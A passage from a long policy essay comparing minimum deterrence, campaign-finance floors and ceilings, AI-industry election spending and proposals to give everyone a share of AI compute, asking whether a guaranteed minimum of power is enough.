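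Other explanations have less to do with survival. According to Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy cited in Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Beijing believed that looking weak was encouraging the United States to be more assertive. *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States* (Lee and Lee, 2025) argues that China wants political and psychological effects that would help it subdue an adversary. Some American officials and analysts think China is seeking parity, or preparing to coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war.

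The kind of forces China builds is better evidence of its motives than the number of warheads, because a state that needed 1,000 to be sure of retaliating would build as many as one that wanted them for prestige. CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that China is probably adopting an early-warning system that would let it launch before incoming missiles landed, which would help its weapons survive. China also doesn't seem to have put multiple warheads on the missiles in its new silo fields, though it has the technology. Both fit Zhang's explanation better than a sprint to parity, but they are compatible with a mixture of motives. If Zhang is right, the build-up should slow once China's leaders trust their weapons to survive, but it may continue well beyond that point if they also want Washington to treat them with more respect.

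France has raised its floor too. In March 2026, President Macron ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and announced that France would stop publishing the number. He said that deterrence did not require matching rivals' arsenals, but that rivals' defences were improving and several adversaries might act together. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* describes this as a move from a fixed cap of 300 warheads to a "dynamic model of sufficiency". It also suggests that 290 warheads might have been enough to deter attackers, but that France wanted a larger force to reassure its European allies. If so, part of the increase is meant for allies who judge their protection by the number of weapons.

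### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 how such increases can feed on each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. They respond in kind, and everyone may end up less safe even if nobody wanted to attack. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) argues that one is emerging between China and the United States, involving both conventional and nuclear weapons.

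Jervis argued that the dilemma is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when weapons for attack look like weapons for defence. When both are true, each state has a reason to strike first and can't tell whether its neighbour is arming out of fear or ambition. States can protect themselves without alarming anyone if defence is easier and the weapons look different. On the street of distrustful households, high walls would cause less trouble than more guards, because guards can also be used to attack a neighbour.

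With nuclear weapons, an offensive weapon can threaten a rival's security less than a defensive one. A submarine whose missiles can hit cities, but not silos or other submarines, leaves the rival able to retaliate, so both sides can have one and feel safe. A missile shield over a state's own cities reduces the share of the rival's warheads that would get through, so the rival needs more. Two states can therefore both have enough only if each accepts that the other could destroy its cities. For this reason, Zhang expects the extent of China's build-up to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

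The Soviet Union tried to escape the dilemma under its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who adopted the principle of "reasonable sufficiency" in 1986. For conventional forces, this developed into defensive sufficiency, which means having enough to repel an attack but too little to launch a large one. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The units to be withdrawn included specialists in assault river crossings, which an army needs much more for invading than for defending.

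Soviet experts disagreed about whether sufficiency was an absolute or a relative minimum. Civilian analysts such as Vitaly Zhurkin argued that the country needn't match every Western weapons programme, while senior officers replied that how much was sufficient depended on what the United States and its allies did. The Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could see how a lasting policy of defensive sufficiency would work. Gorbachev also began with far more tanks than NATO had in Europe, so his cuts narrowed the gap as well as making an invasion harder. Still, unlike minimum deterrence, defensive sufficiency reduces the amount of force a state's neighbours need, because the state gives up the means of attack.

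### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a similar form of deterrence for AI. They argue that a state with vastly more powerful AI would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. Rivals would therefore disable a threatening project before it succeeded. Since every state could foresee this, none would try to race ahead. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

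*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how a state might escalate, starting with cyberattacks or tampering with a rival's AI models and ending with the destruction of data centres or chip factories. There are precedents, such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But this kind of deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it.

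Both conditions may be hard to maintain. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI could improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage would no longer be feasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The weaker side could lose its ability to sabotage the stronger side's project just as it was pulling ahead.

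Sabotage is also harder to time than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear state can wait until someone attacks it, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. A state that relies on sabotage has to act before the dangerous AI exists, and has to decide from incomplete evidence how far ahead a rival can safely get. If it acts too early, it may start a war over a harmless project.

MAIM also works differently from a floor. France doesn't need to limit Russia's warheads, because it can retaliate however many Russia has. Under MAIM, states threaten sabotage to stop anyone from getting too far ahead, so they need a minimum of destructive capability to enforce a limit on the gap. States without that capability would have to hope that the limit the great powers enforced on one another also protected them.

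### Could people have deterrents of their own?

Minimum deterrence worked, so far as it did, because a few warheads could do unbearable damage, enough of them might survive, and attackers' defences couldn't reliably stop them. The attacker also had to know who would retaliate and believe that they would do it. A person or small group can sometimes meet similar conditions without weapons:

| Condition | A union of factory workers | An employee with evidence of fraud |
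|---|---|---|
| The damage is unbearable | A long strike can ruin the owner, unless the owner can replace the workers | Publication can ruin the company, if courts or customers care |
| Enough survives a first blow | The union has savings, and the owner can't dismiss everyone at once | A lawyer and a journalist have copies |
| The stronger side can't block it | The owner has no large stocks or second factory | The company doesn't control the courts or the press |
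| The threat is believable | The workers can bear the loss of wages | The employee can bear the loss of the job |

The union can deter the owner without being as rich, and one decisive document is as useful to the employee as a thousand-page file. But both deterrents are fragile. If machines could do the workers' jobs, a strike would do little damage however well organized. The employee depends on honest courts, and so faces the guarantor problem again. Publishing the evidence also uses up the threat, leaving the employee with nothing to deter the company from later revenge.

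Most people can't make a comparable threat, and giving each of them one that worked like a nuclear weapon would be disastrous. Suppose a million people could each destroy a city, and each had only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of losing at least one city in any given year would be 63%. So although a minimum of destructive power may be tolerable among nine nuclear states, it can't be extended to everyone.

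Even a reliable deterrent protects its owner only from attacks serious enough to justify a terrible response. In 2025, drones from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers. In May of that year, India struck Pakistani bases believed to have nuclear missions, and both countries kept the fighting conventional. If Helen could ruin Victor by publishing a document that would also ruin her, he probably wouldn't seize her house. But she would be unlikely to publish it to save one metre of her garden, so he could take the garden a metre at a time.

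## What happened where governments set floors or ceilings on political spending?

Most people can't deter the powerful, but in a democracy they can help choose who governs, and campaign money affects what they hear before they vote. Some governments guarantee a minimum of campaign funding, while others limit how much anyone may spend. Their experience is some of the best evidence on whether a minimum is enough to protect people's voice.

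The political theorist Charles Beitz argued in *Political Equality* (1989) that campaign rules should guarantee every candidate enough money to be heard but not cap spending. Cohen (1996) took the same position in *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy*. A floor lets voters hear a poor candidate without limiting how much they hear from a rich one. Estlund similarly preferred an unequal debate to one in which each side got two minutes.

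Others think a floor is not enough. The New Rambler's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform* reviews a book in which the American legal scholar Richard Hasen defends spending limits as a way to promote political equality, as long as they don't suppress too much speech or competition. Rawls's demand that political liberties have nearly equal worth for rich and poor also suggests that a floor is not enough.

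The disagreement depends partly on what campaign money does. If a candidate needs $50,000 to send every household a leaflet, the floor can stay at that amount, but if voters are swayed by whichever candidate they hear from most, it has to rise with the rival's spending. A cap alone could still leave a candidate with $100 facing one who spends up to the cap. A floor of $50,000 and a cap of $500,000 together limit the gap to ten to one.

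### A fixed floor in Seattle

Seattle voters approved a floor for citizens in 2015. The city gives every registered voter four $25 vouchers in each election cycle to donate to candidates for city office (Griffith and Noonen, 2022, *The effects of public campaign funding*). To redeem vouchers, candidates must accept lower limits on private donations and on their total spending. If a rival and the groups supporting that rival spend too much, the city can release a candidate from the spending limit, but it doesn't provide extra vouchers.

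The floor is less universal than it looks, because the city could not have paid for every voter to use their vouchers. A property tax provided $3 million a year for the programme's first ten years. Over a two-year cycle, that would pay for about 60,000 people to use all their vouchers, even with no administrative costs, and Seattle has several hundred thousand voters. The city could afford the programme only because fewer than one in ten people used their vouchers.

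Still, the vouchers brought in many new donors. Griffith and Noonen compared Seattle's council elections, before and after the programme began, with elections in other cities in Washington and California. In an early version of their study, whose abstract is on Election Law Blog, they estimate that vouchers increased total contributions by 62 to 100% and the number of donors by 400%. People who gave less than $200 to a campaign accounted for all of the increase.

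This method works only if Seattle would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other cities. Seattle was the only city with vouchers, so anything else that drew unusual interest to its elections could have affected the estimates. But it is hard to think of another change that would have increased the number of small donors fivefold.

The Brennan Center's *Voucher-Funded Seattle Candidates Relied More on Constituents than on Non-Constituent Donors* reports that candidates who used vouchers in the 2017 general elections for two council seats raised 93% of their funds from Seattle residents, compared with 76% for all candidates for the same seats in 2015. According to Sludge's (2025) summary of a book by the sociologists Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe, older, richer and white residents still use vouchers more than others do, but the differences are smaller than they are for cash donations.

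Grimes (2025), in *In Seattle Elections, Dark Money Follows Competition, Not Democracy Vouchers*, adds that more candidates ran and incumbents won by smaller margins. Grimes works for the Sightline Institute, which led the programme's design, so her favourable view is unsurprising, but studies of public funding elsewhere have also found that such funding increases competition.

Outside spending rose too. The US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that governments may not limit what people spend on their own political messages if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Critics say that vouchers simply pushed big donors into outside spending. Grimes replies that outside spending rose as much or more in Oakland, San Diego and Spokane. In a preliminary analysis by Heerwig, vouchers had no apparent effect on it once she controlled for how competitive elections were.

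But vouchers may increase outside spending by making elections more competitive, and controlling for competition would hide that effect. Grimes accepts that this may have happened. If so, a floor can unintentionally lead the strongest to spend more, just as Victor might hire more guards after the city gave Helen some.

Amazon's part in Seattle's council election shows how large outside spending can be. In 2018, the council passed a tax on large employers and repealed it within a month. A consultant to the campaign against the tax told a business meeting that the goal was "a new city council", according to Demos (2021). In the 2019 election, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to the Seattle chamber of commerce's political committee, as much as 15,000 residents could give by using all their vouchers.

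Seven of the nine council seats were up for election, and the committee's candidates won only two. Amazon had spent far more than any resident, but in 2020 the new council did the opposite of what the company wanted and passed a payroll tax that would raise over four times as much as the one the council had repealed.

Vouchers don't deserve all the credit for this. Amazon's donation became an issue in the campaign and may have turned voters against the candidates it was meant to help. In 2023, though, candidates with business support won most of the seats. The council also didn't treat the floor as enough, and in 2020 it banned political spending by companies with significant foreign ownership, a category broad enough to include Amazon.

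### A rising floor in Arizona

Arizona tried a floor that rose with the opponent's spending. Under a law that voters passed in 1998, candidates who gave up private fundraising received a public grant. If a privately funded rival spent more than the grant, the state gave the publicly funded candidate about a dollar for each extra dollar, up to a total of three times the original grant. Spending by independent groups on the rival's side also counted toward the rival's total.

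Suppose the grant is $20,000, and voters are influenced by each candidate's share of the total spending, as in the simple ratio form of a contest function. Ignoring a small deduction for fundraising costs, the trigger changes the publicly funded candidate's share as follows:

| Rival spends | Share with a fixed grant | Share with Arizona's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $60,000 | 25% | 50% |
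| $120,000 | 14% | 33% |

The floor rises with the rival's spending until that spending reaches $60,000. Up to that point, the rival can't gain a larger share by spending more. If two publicly funded candidates face the same rival, each gets a dollar for every dollar the rival spends. Gora's *Don’t Feed the Alligators* quotes a privately funded candidate who compared spending above the threshold to feeding "the alligator trying to eat me".

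In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down the trigger by five votes to four in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the law burdened speech because spending money on it could trigger public funding for the speaker's opponents. Independent groups, unlike privately funded candidates, could not have chosen public money instead, so they had to change their message, keep quiet or trigger payments to a candidate they opposed. The majority also held that the state may not burden speech to equalize candidates' resources.

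Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the law stopped nobody from speaking and paid for more speech. Arizona could lawfully have given candidates three times the grant at the start. But she argued that no fixed amount suits every race, because a small grant won't attract candidates who expect strong opposition and a large one wastes public money in easy races. The trigger let the state pay only what each race required.

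Kagan's argument supports a relative threshold on practical grounds, because a government can't know in advance how much is enough if that depends on what a rival spends. But Roberts had identified a real drawback, because the trigger protected one candidate by making the other's extra spending less useful. Someone who cared only about winning would have had a reason to spend less.

The Supreme Court suspended the matching payments in June 2010, in the middle of a campaign, which provides some evidence on whether the payments had led people to spend less. The political scientist Conor Dowling and colleagues reasoned that candidates who had been holding back would then spend more, but found no sign that they did. One interrupted campaign can't rule out an effect, especially on groups that had already made their plans, but it suggests that any effect was not large.

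Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2015), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, discuss the ruling and use contest theory to model elections with public funding. *Making Arizona Free Enterprise Kick the Bucket* proposes replacing the trigger with a fixed sum of public money for each race, to stay consistent with the Court's rulings. If the sum is $40,000 and both major candidates accept public funding, they get $20,000 each. If only one accepts, that candidate gets all of it. This gives a rich candidate a reason to join, because staying out doubles the opponent's grant. But the sum doesn't rise with private spending, so a rich candidate who stayed out and spent $120,000 would still account for three-quarters of the total.

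### Ceilings in Canada

Canada limits how much third parties, meaning people and groups other than candidates and political parties, may spend on election advertising. A law passed in 2000 let each one spend up to $150,000 nationwide, with no more than $3,000 in any one district. Stephen Harper, who later became prime minister, challenged these limits as head of a conservative advocacy group.

The Supreme Court of Canada upheld limits on third-party election advertising spending by six votes to three in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). The majority accepted equality in debate as a legitimate aim and thought that without limits, rich people and groups could dominate political debate and drown out everyone else. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in the 1970s that restricting some people's speech to enhance the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". Tham (2015)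 calls this ruling infamous in *A Cautionary Note on Political Equality as a Constitutional Principle*.

The dissenting judges in *Harper* objected that the limits were too low for citizens to communicate effectively with the country. A single full-page advertisement in the main newspapers cost about $425,000, nearly three times the national limit. The majority agreed that a ceiling must be high enough for voters to be properly informed. A ceiling therefore needs a floor, as equal speaking time did in Estlund's example.

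The majority admitted that nobody had conclusively proved that third-party advertising distorted elections, but they thought a reasoned fear of this harm was enough. American courts take the opposite approach and put the burden of proof on the government. Because the evidence about influence is so uncertain, it matters a great deal which side bears that burden.

The limits applied only during the official campaign, so groups could avoid them by spending earlier. Before the 2015 campaign, for example, a union-backed group ran advertisements attacking Harper's government. In 2018, Parliament added a separate limit for the weeks before a campaign.

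Ontario went further and limited third parties to about $600,000 for the whole year before a provincial campaign. Political parties faced a limit of $1 million for the last six months of that year, and none for the first six. The third-party limit was supposed to prevent a gap in spending, but it created one by letting Ontario's politicians spend more than their critics. In 2025, the Supreme Court of Canada struck it down by five votes to four because it let parties drown out other voices.

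### Ceilings in the United Kingdom

Britain combines ceilings on political spending with a floor. The law has limited candidates' spending since 1883 and parties' national spending since 2000. Broadcasters may not sell political advertising on television or radio, but they give the larger parties free airtime.

The best study of its effects is Alexander Fouirnaies's 2021 analysis of more than 70,000 parliamentary candidates from 1885 to 2019. Fouirnaies compared constituencies where reforms had changed the spending limit with those where it had stayed the same. Where the limit rose, campaigns cost more, fewer candidates ran and elections became less competitive. Incumbents also gained a larger advantage in both money and votes.

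These results count against the common worry that ceilings protect incumbents by keeping challengers unknown. They are also better evidence than comparing what winners and losers spent, since donors often give to candidates who are likely to win anyway. But the study concerns limits on local candidates in a country without paid television advertising, so limits might not have the same effects in the United States.

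British campaigners have also found ways around the ceilings. In the 2015 general election, the Conservative Party bused activists to closely contested constituencies and reported the cost as national spending, although some of it should have counted towards the much lower local limits. The Electoral Commission, which enforces the rules for parties, fined the party £70,000 for this and other reporting failures.

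A year later, in the referendum on leaving the European Union, the official Leave campaign had a spending limit of £7 million. It paid more than £675,000 to a data company for work on behalf of a smaller Leave group. The commission found that the two groups had worked together, which put the official campaign nearly £450,000 over its limit. Two years after the vote, it fined the campaign £61,000, about a seventh of the excess. A fine that small and that late gives campaigns little reason to obey the limit.

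We don't know whether the extra money affected the result. Leave won by more than a million votes, and £450,000 was a small part of what the two sides spent. But a fine can't overturn the result, so regulators need to enforce a spending ceiling during the campaign.

In 2023, Britain's Conservative government raised the national limit on party spending by about 80%, which roughly restored its real value in 2000. A party contesting every seat in Great Britain could now spend about £34 million. Few parties can raise anything close to that, so in practice the limit restricts only the richest.

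### The United States removes another ceiling

The United States has few ceilings left. It still limits direct contributions to candidates, but anyone may spend unlimited amounts independently. In June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* to strike down the limits on what political parties may spend in coordination with their candidates.

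Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that Congress may restrict campaign finance only to prevent the exchange of money for official favours, or the appearance of it, and not to reduce anyone's influence or level the playing field. The majority thought that disclosure, the remaining limits on contributions, and rules against earmarking party donations for a particular candidate were enough to prevent corruption.

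Kagan, again dissenting, worked out how a donor could now get around the limit on contributions. One person may give a candidate $7,000 for the primary and general elections together. But the same person can write a single cheque for $551,300 to a joint fund, with $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each of fifty state parties. The state parties usually pass their shares to the national party, which may now use the money to pay the candidate's bills. A donor could therefore support a candidate with nearly 79 times the $7,000 limit.

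Kavanaugh replied that an agreement to direct the money to one candidate would still be illegal. Kagan argued that nobody needs an agreement, since the donor and the candidate both know where the money will go.

Although the majority rejected levelling as an aim, they were concerned about the gap between political action committees, which had raised $15.7 billion in the 2024 election cycle, and parties, which had raised only $2.7 billion. They thought the limits could help keep parties behind, so their remedy was to let parties spend more. This is consistent with their view of free speech, but such a remedy helps only those who can raise more money, which most citizens can't do.

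### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry's spending in the 2026 congressional elections shows what can happen without ceilings. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

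Leading the Future, one of two rival networks, wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. Its major donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other network, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred a nonprofit associated with Public First from using the company's millions on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

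Sledge calculated from federal records that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress, had helped write the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First supported him. He lost, although Stan's figures suggest that Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

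The industry did no better in November. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) describes anger at data centres as one reason for Democratic victories. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

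A record of wins and losses is poor evidence of whether money buys power. For example, the crypto industry has used similar tactics. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that candidates supported by Fairshake, the industry's main super PAC network, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Fairshake's overall success rate of over 90% is therefore weak evidence of its influence. Its losses are also weak evidence that it lacks influence, because a group may spend most where its candidate is in trouble, and the candidate might have lost by more without the money.

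The contest over Bores is also hard to interpret. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a particular opponent without clearly gaining a supporter. Both networks spent millions, so their efforts may have partly cancelled out. Even so, voters in the district hardly had an equal say, because two groups of very rich donors helped decide which issues the campaign was about, even if neither could decide who won.

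Money can also influence lawmakers without changing any election. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says one aim of AI companies' spending is to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of a super PAC, the super PAC has gained influence without spending anything on that legislator's race. White thinks much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress comes from this kind of fear, and that the industry's losses have weakened that leverage.

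We can't measure this influence from spending records, because they don't show which bills legislators would have introduced if Leading the Future had not existed. After the election, the network still had just over $20 million, more than enough to spend as much against each of two more legislators as it had against Bores.

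## Would a universal share of AI give everyone enough power?

Seattle gave every voter a small share of campaign money. Some people, including the heads of two companies that build AI, now want to give everyone a share of AI. Their proposals differ in what people would receive, and therefore in whether anyone would gain security or voice.

### From compute to collective ownership

In May 2024, Sam Altman wondered on a podcast whether "universal basic compute" might suit the future better than a universal basic income. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. According to the transcript in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, everybody would get a share of the compute for GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. They could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that Altman gave no further details.

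He was just as tentative in *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025. He worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and mentioned a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. But he thought simply making AI as cheap as possible might work too. He wanted anyone in 2035 to be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone combined had in 2025. This absolute threshold is extremely generous, but the world could reach it while a few companies had billions of times more.

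Later that year, Altman suggested dividing part of the world's AI capacity equally among all people, as eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* reports. In Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he says he prefers an ownership share in whatever AI creates to a monthly cheque, because the share could grow in value.

In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of policy, compared AI to electricity and clean water. His "right to AI" would cover useful free tools that people could easily switch between, but not unrestricted access to the most advanced systems. OpenAI later included this right among the 20 ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). OpenAI wrote that participation in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models", only on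 access to useful, affordable AI (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*).

This is a sufficientarian position, but OpenAI also wanted people to have "real influence at work, in markets, and through democratic processes". Influence, unlike usefulness, depends largely on how much of it other people have.

The April paper also proposed a public wealth fund, which would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It didn't specify how to finance the fund. Altman had suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size could hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. In 2026, he said he believed in basic income less than he once had. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes him as favouring "collective ownership that could be in compute or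 in equities or something else". By July he was suggesting that leading AI companies should give a US sovereign fund 5% of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

OpenAI calls its ideas exploratory. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 outside projects, one of which will develop a framework for the right to AI and compare models of ownership. Results are due in 2027.

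Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own far more. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, a seven-person commission that would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

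### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg says he wants to distribute superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) and "give every person the ability to direct it". Meta would offer billions of people a free personal agent and auction extra compute.

Zuckerberg doesn't think any single AI system could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict. He wants safety to come from a balance of power, in which people with their own agents check one another as well as companies and governments. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were wrong. He expects justice would be fairer than it is today if everyone had one. He makes similar arguments about cybersecurity and business.

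These examples compare a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone has it. They leave out the world that Meta's plan would create, where everyone has some and the auction winners have much more. Blau found a similar weakness in arguments for political equality that rely on cases of people who have no say.

Suppose Rosa can afford to bid $5 for extra compute to prepare her appeal, and the city can bid $5,000. Zuckerberg says the auction would send capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable, but bids also reflect how much money people have. Rosa would still have her free agent, so whether she has enough power depends largely on how well it performs against a better one.

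Zuckerberg makes an exception to an even balance of power for crime and terrorism, where he writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than the people they keep in check. This is sensible, but it brings back the guarantor problem, since someone also has to keep the defenders in check.

His hardest problem is AI that improves itself. He thinks such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies commit the "significant majority" of their compute to people's own goals. But if only the self-improving system had the hundredfold gain, it could outweigh everyone else with just 1% of the world's compute. Giving people a majority of the compute would protect them only if their agents quickly got the same improvements.

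### Maria's tokens

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, warns that justice, opportunity and self-government could go to those with the largest AI budgets. He wants Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens, the small pieces of text by which companies measure the use of language models. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk, and people could spend their allowance with any certified provider. Congress could pay for this with a charge on the revenue of the largest AI developers or with money from an existing fund for broadband access.

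In Frazier's example, Maria owns a taqueria in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer used AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer used it to deny a claim, and her largest competitor used it to undercut her prices. Maria has a free chatbot that cuts her off after five exchanges.

An allowance would probably help Maria most with the insurer. If the denial rests on a factual mistake, as in Rosa's case, she needs only enough tokens to prove the mistake to a fair official. The eviction is more of a contest, since the landlord's lawyer can answer her arguments. A fixed allowance might achieve very little against the competitor, because the competitor can keep buying more AI to cut its costs.

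Frazier cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to legal questions over other professors' answers 75% of the time. So Maria could plausibly get good legal advice from an AI system. But the study did not test whether a tenant with AI can beat a landlord who also has it.

### Income, an asset, capacity or a vote

A share of AI can be income, an asset people can sell, capacity they can use, or a vote over how companies build and run it. Some proposals combine these. Altman's slice of compute, for example, is capacity that people could either use or sell.

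| What people get | Where it appears | What it adds to security | What it adds to voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | OpenAI's public wealth fund, Sanders's dividend | Money for rent, better locks or a lawyer | Only what money can buy, such as campaign donations |
| A saleable asset | Altman's slice of compute | Savings for an emergency, until the owner sells | Some bargaining power, if owners hold out together |
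| Usable capacity | The right to AI, Meta's free agents, Frazier's tokens | Help in spotting fraud and contesting decisions | Help in following debates, writing and organizing |
| A vote | Sanders's commission | A way to stop a company from doing something dangerous | A say over the system itself, if citizens control the commission |

Sanders values his fund at $7 trillion. If it paid out 5% a year, each American would get just over $1,000, about as much as Alaska's oil fund pays each resident, according to Prospect. At the same valuations and payout rate, Altman's 5% stake would give each person about $100. Maria would welcome either sum, but neither would give her any control over her insurer's AI system. According to Fortune (2026), public ownership also wouldn't necessarily make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause.

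AI capacity does more for people who need to contest something, such as Rosa and Maria, because it gives them help they might not otherwise be able to afford. It improves their voice mainly by helping them make their case, but it doesn't oblige anyone to listen.

Only a vote gives people a say over the AI companies themselves, and most of the proposals don't include one. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes giving workers formal input on how employers use AI, and creating representative processes for public input on how companies design it, but companies could ignore this input. Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. This restrains Zuckerberg to some extent, but users don't choose the directors.

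Sanders's bill goes furthest. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block a company's proposals, but it would need support from other shareholders to pass its own. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also asks for equal representation on the companies' boards. A 5% stake would give much less influence. At a company like Meta, which Zuckerberg describes as founder-controlled, the founder could presumably always outvote it.

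Even under Sanders's bill, citizens would influence AI companies only through the president and senators who choose the commission. People who already have little influence on elections because of the role of money would have little say over the commission either. A government that depended on dividends from AI companies might also be slow to restrain them. President Trump has his own plan to give Americans equity in AI companies, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism for it existed.

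### A minute a day

Suppose five companies each own 14% of the world's compute, and eight billion people split the other 30% equally as a universal share. Each company then has about 3.7 billion times as much compute as one person. But if 100 million people pool their shares, they have 0.375% of the total, and each company has only about 37 times as much as the pool.

Actual ownership is close to this. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the world's total was equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. If everyone shared the remaining 29% equally, there would be one H100 for about every 1,400 people, and each person could use it for about a minute a day.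 Google, which owned about a quarter of the total, would have nearly 70 times as much compute as 100 million people combined.

These figures overstate how much compute the five companies use themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that compute a company rents out still counts as the owner's, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use. About half of Google's compute goes to its cloud business, but even the other half is more than three billion times one person's minute.

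A minute may be enough for some purposes. Altman estimates that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, a minute in two years would do as much as 100 minutes today, which might be plenty to check one decision about Rosa's benefits. The improvement would help her less in a contest with the city, because the city's compute would become more productive too.

Altman also claims that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. Fewer than ten of these increases then separate a company from one person, and fewer than two separate it from the pool. This makes the gap look much less alarming, and suggests that the floor for some tasks might rise slowly.

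But instead of spending all its compute on making one system smarter, a company can run millions of agents at once, so it could fight every customer's complaint as hard as it fought Maria's. Altman also thinks the value of extra intelligence grows extremely fast. If he is right, being two steps ahead could still be decisive.

Pooling would help most where people share an interest. Tenants in a city could investigate its landlords together, or patients could use their shares for research into a rare disease. Members could vote on what the pool does, which would give them a voice as well as capacity. But somebody has to organize the pool, and each member may prefer to leave that to the others, like the fifty households that could have stood up to Victor. A pool would also need 3.7 billion members to match one of the five companies.

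### Can people keep their share?

People who badly need money may sell their compute as soon as they get it. Altman treats resale as an advantage, and it is one for someone who can't pay the rent. But if 100 million people sold their shares to one of the five companies, that company's part of the world's compute would rise only from 14% to 14.375%, while the sellers would lose everything they could have done by pooling their compute.

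A monthly allowance limits the harm from people selling their share, because nobody can sell more than a month at a time unless the rules allow it. A government could also ban resale, just as it bans the sale of votes. Under Anderson's theory, people can't sign away the capabilities they need to stand as equals, which supports a ban if access to AI is one of them. A ban would be hard on anyone who needed food more than tokens, so it would be fairer if people also had an adequate income.

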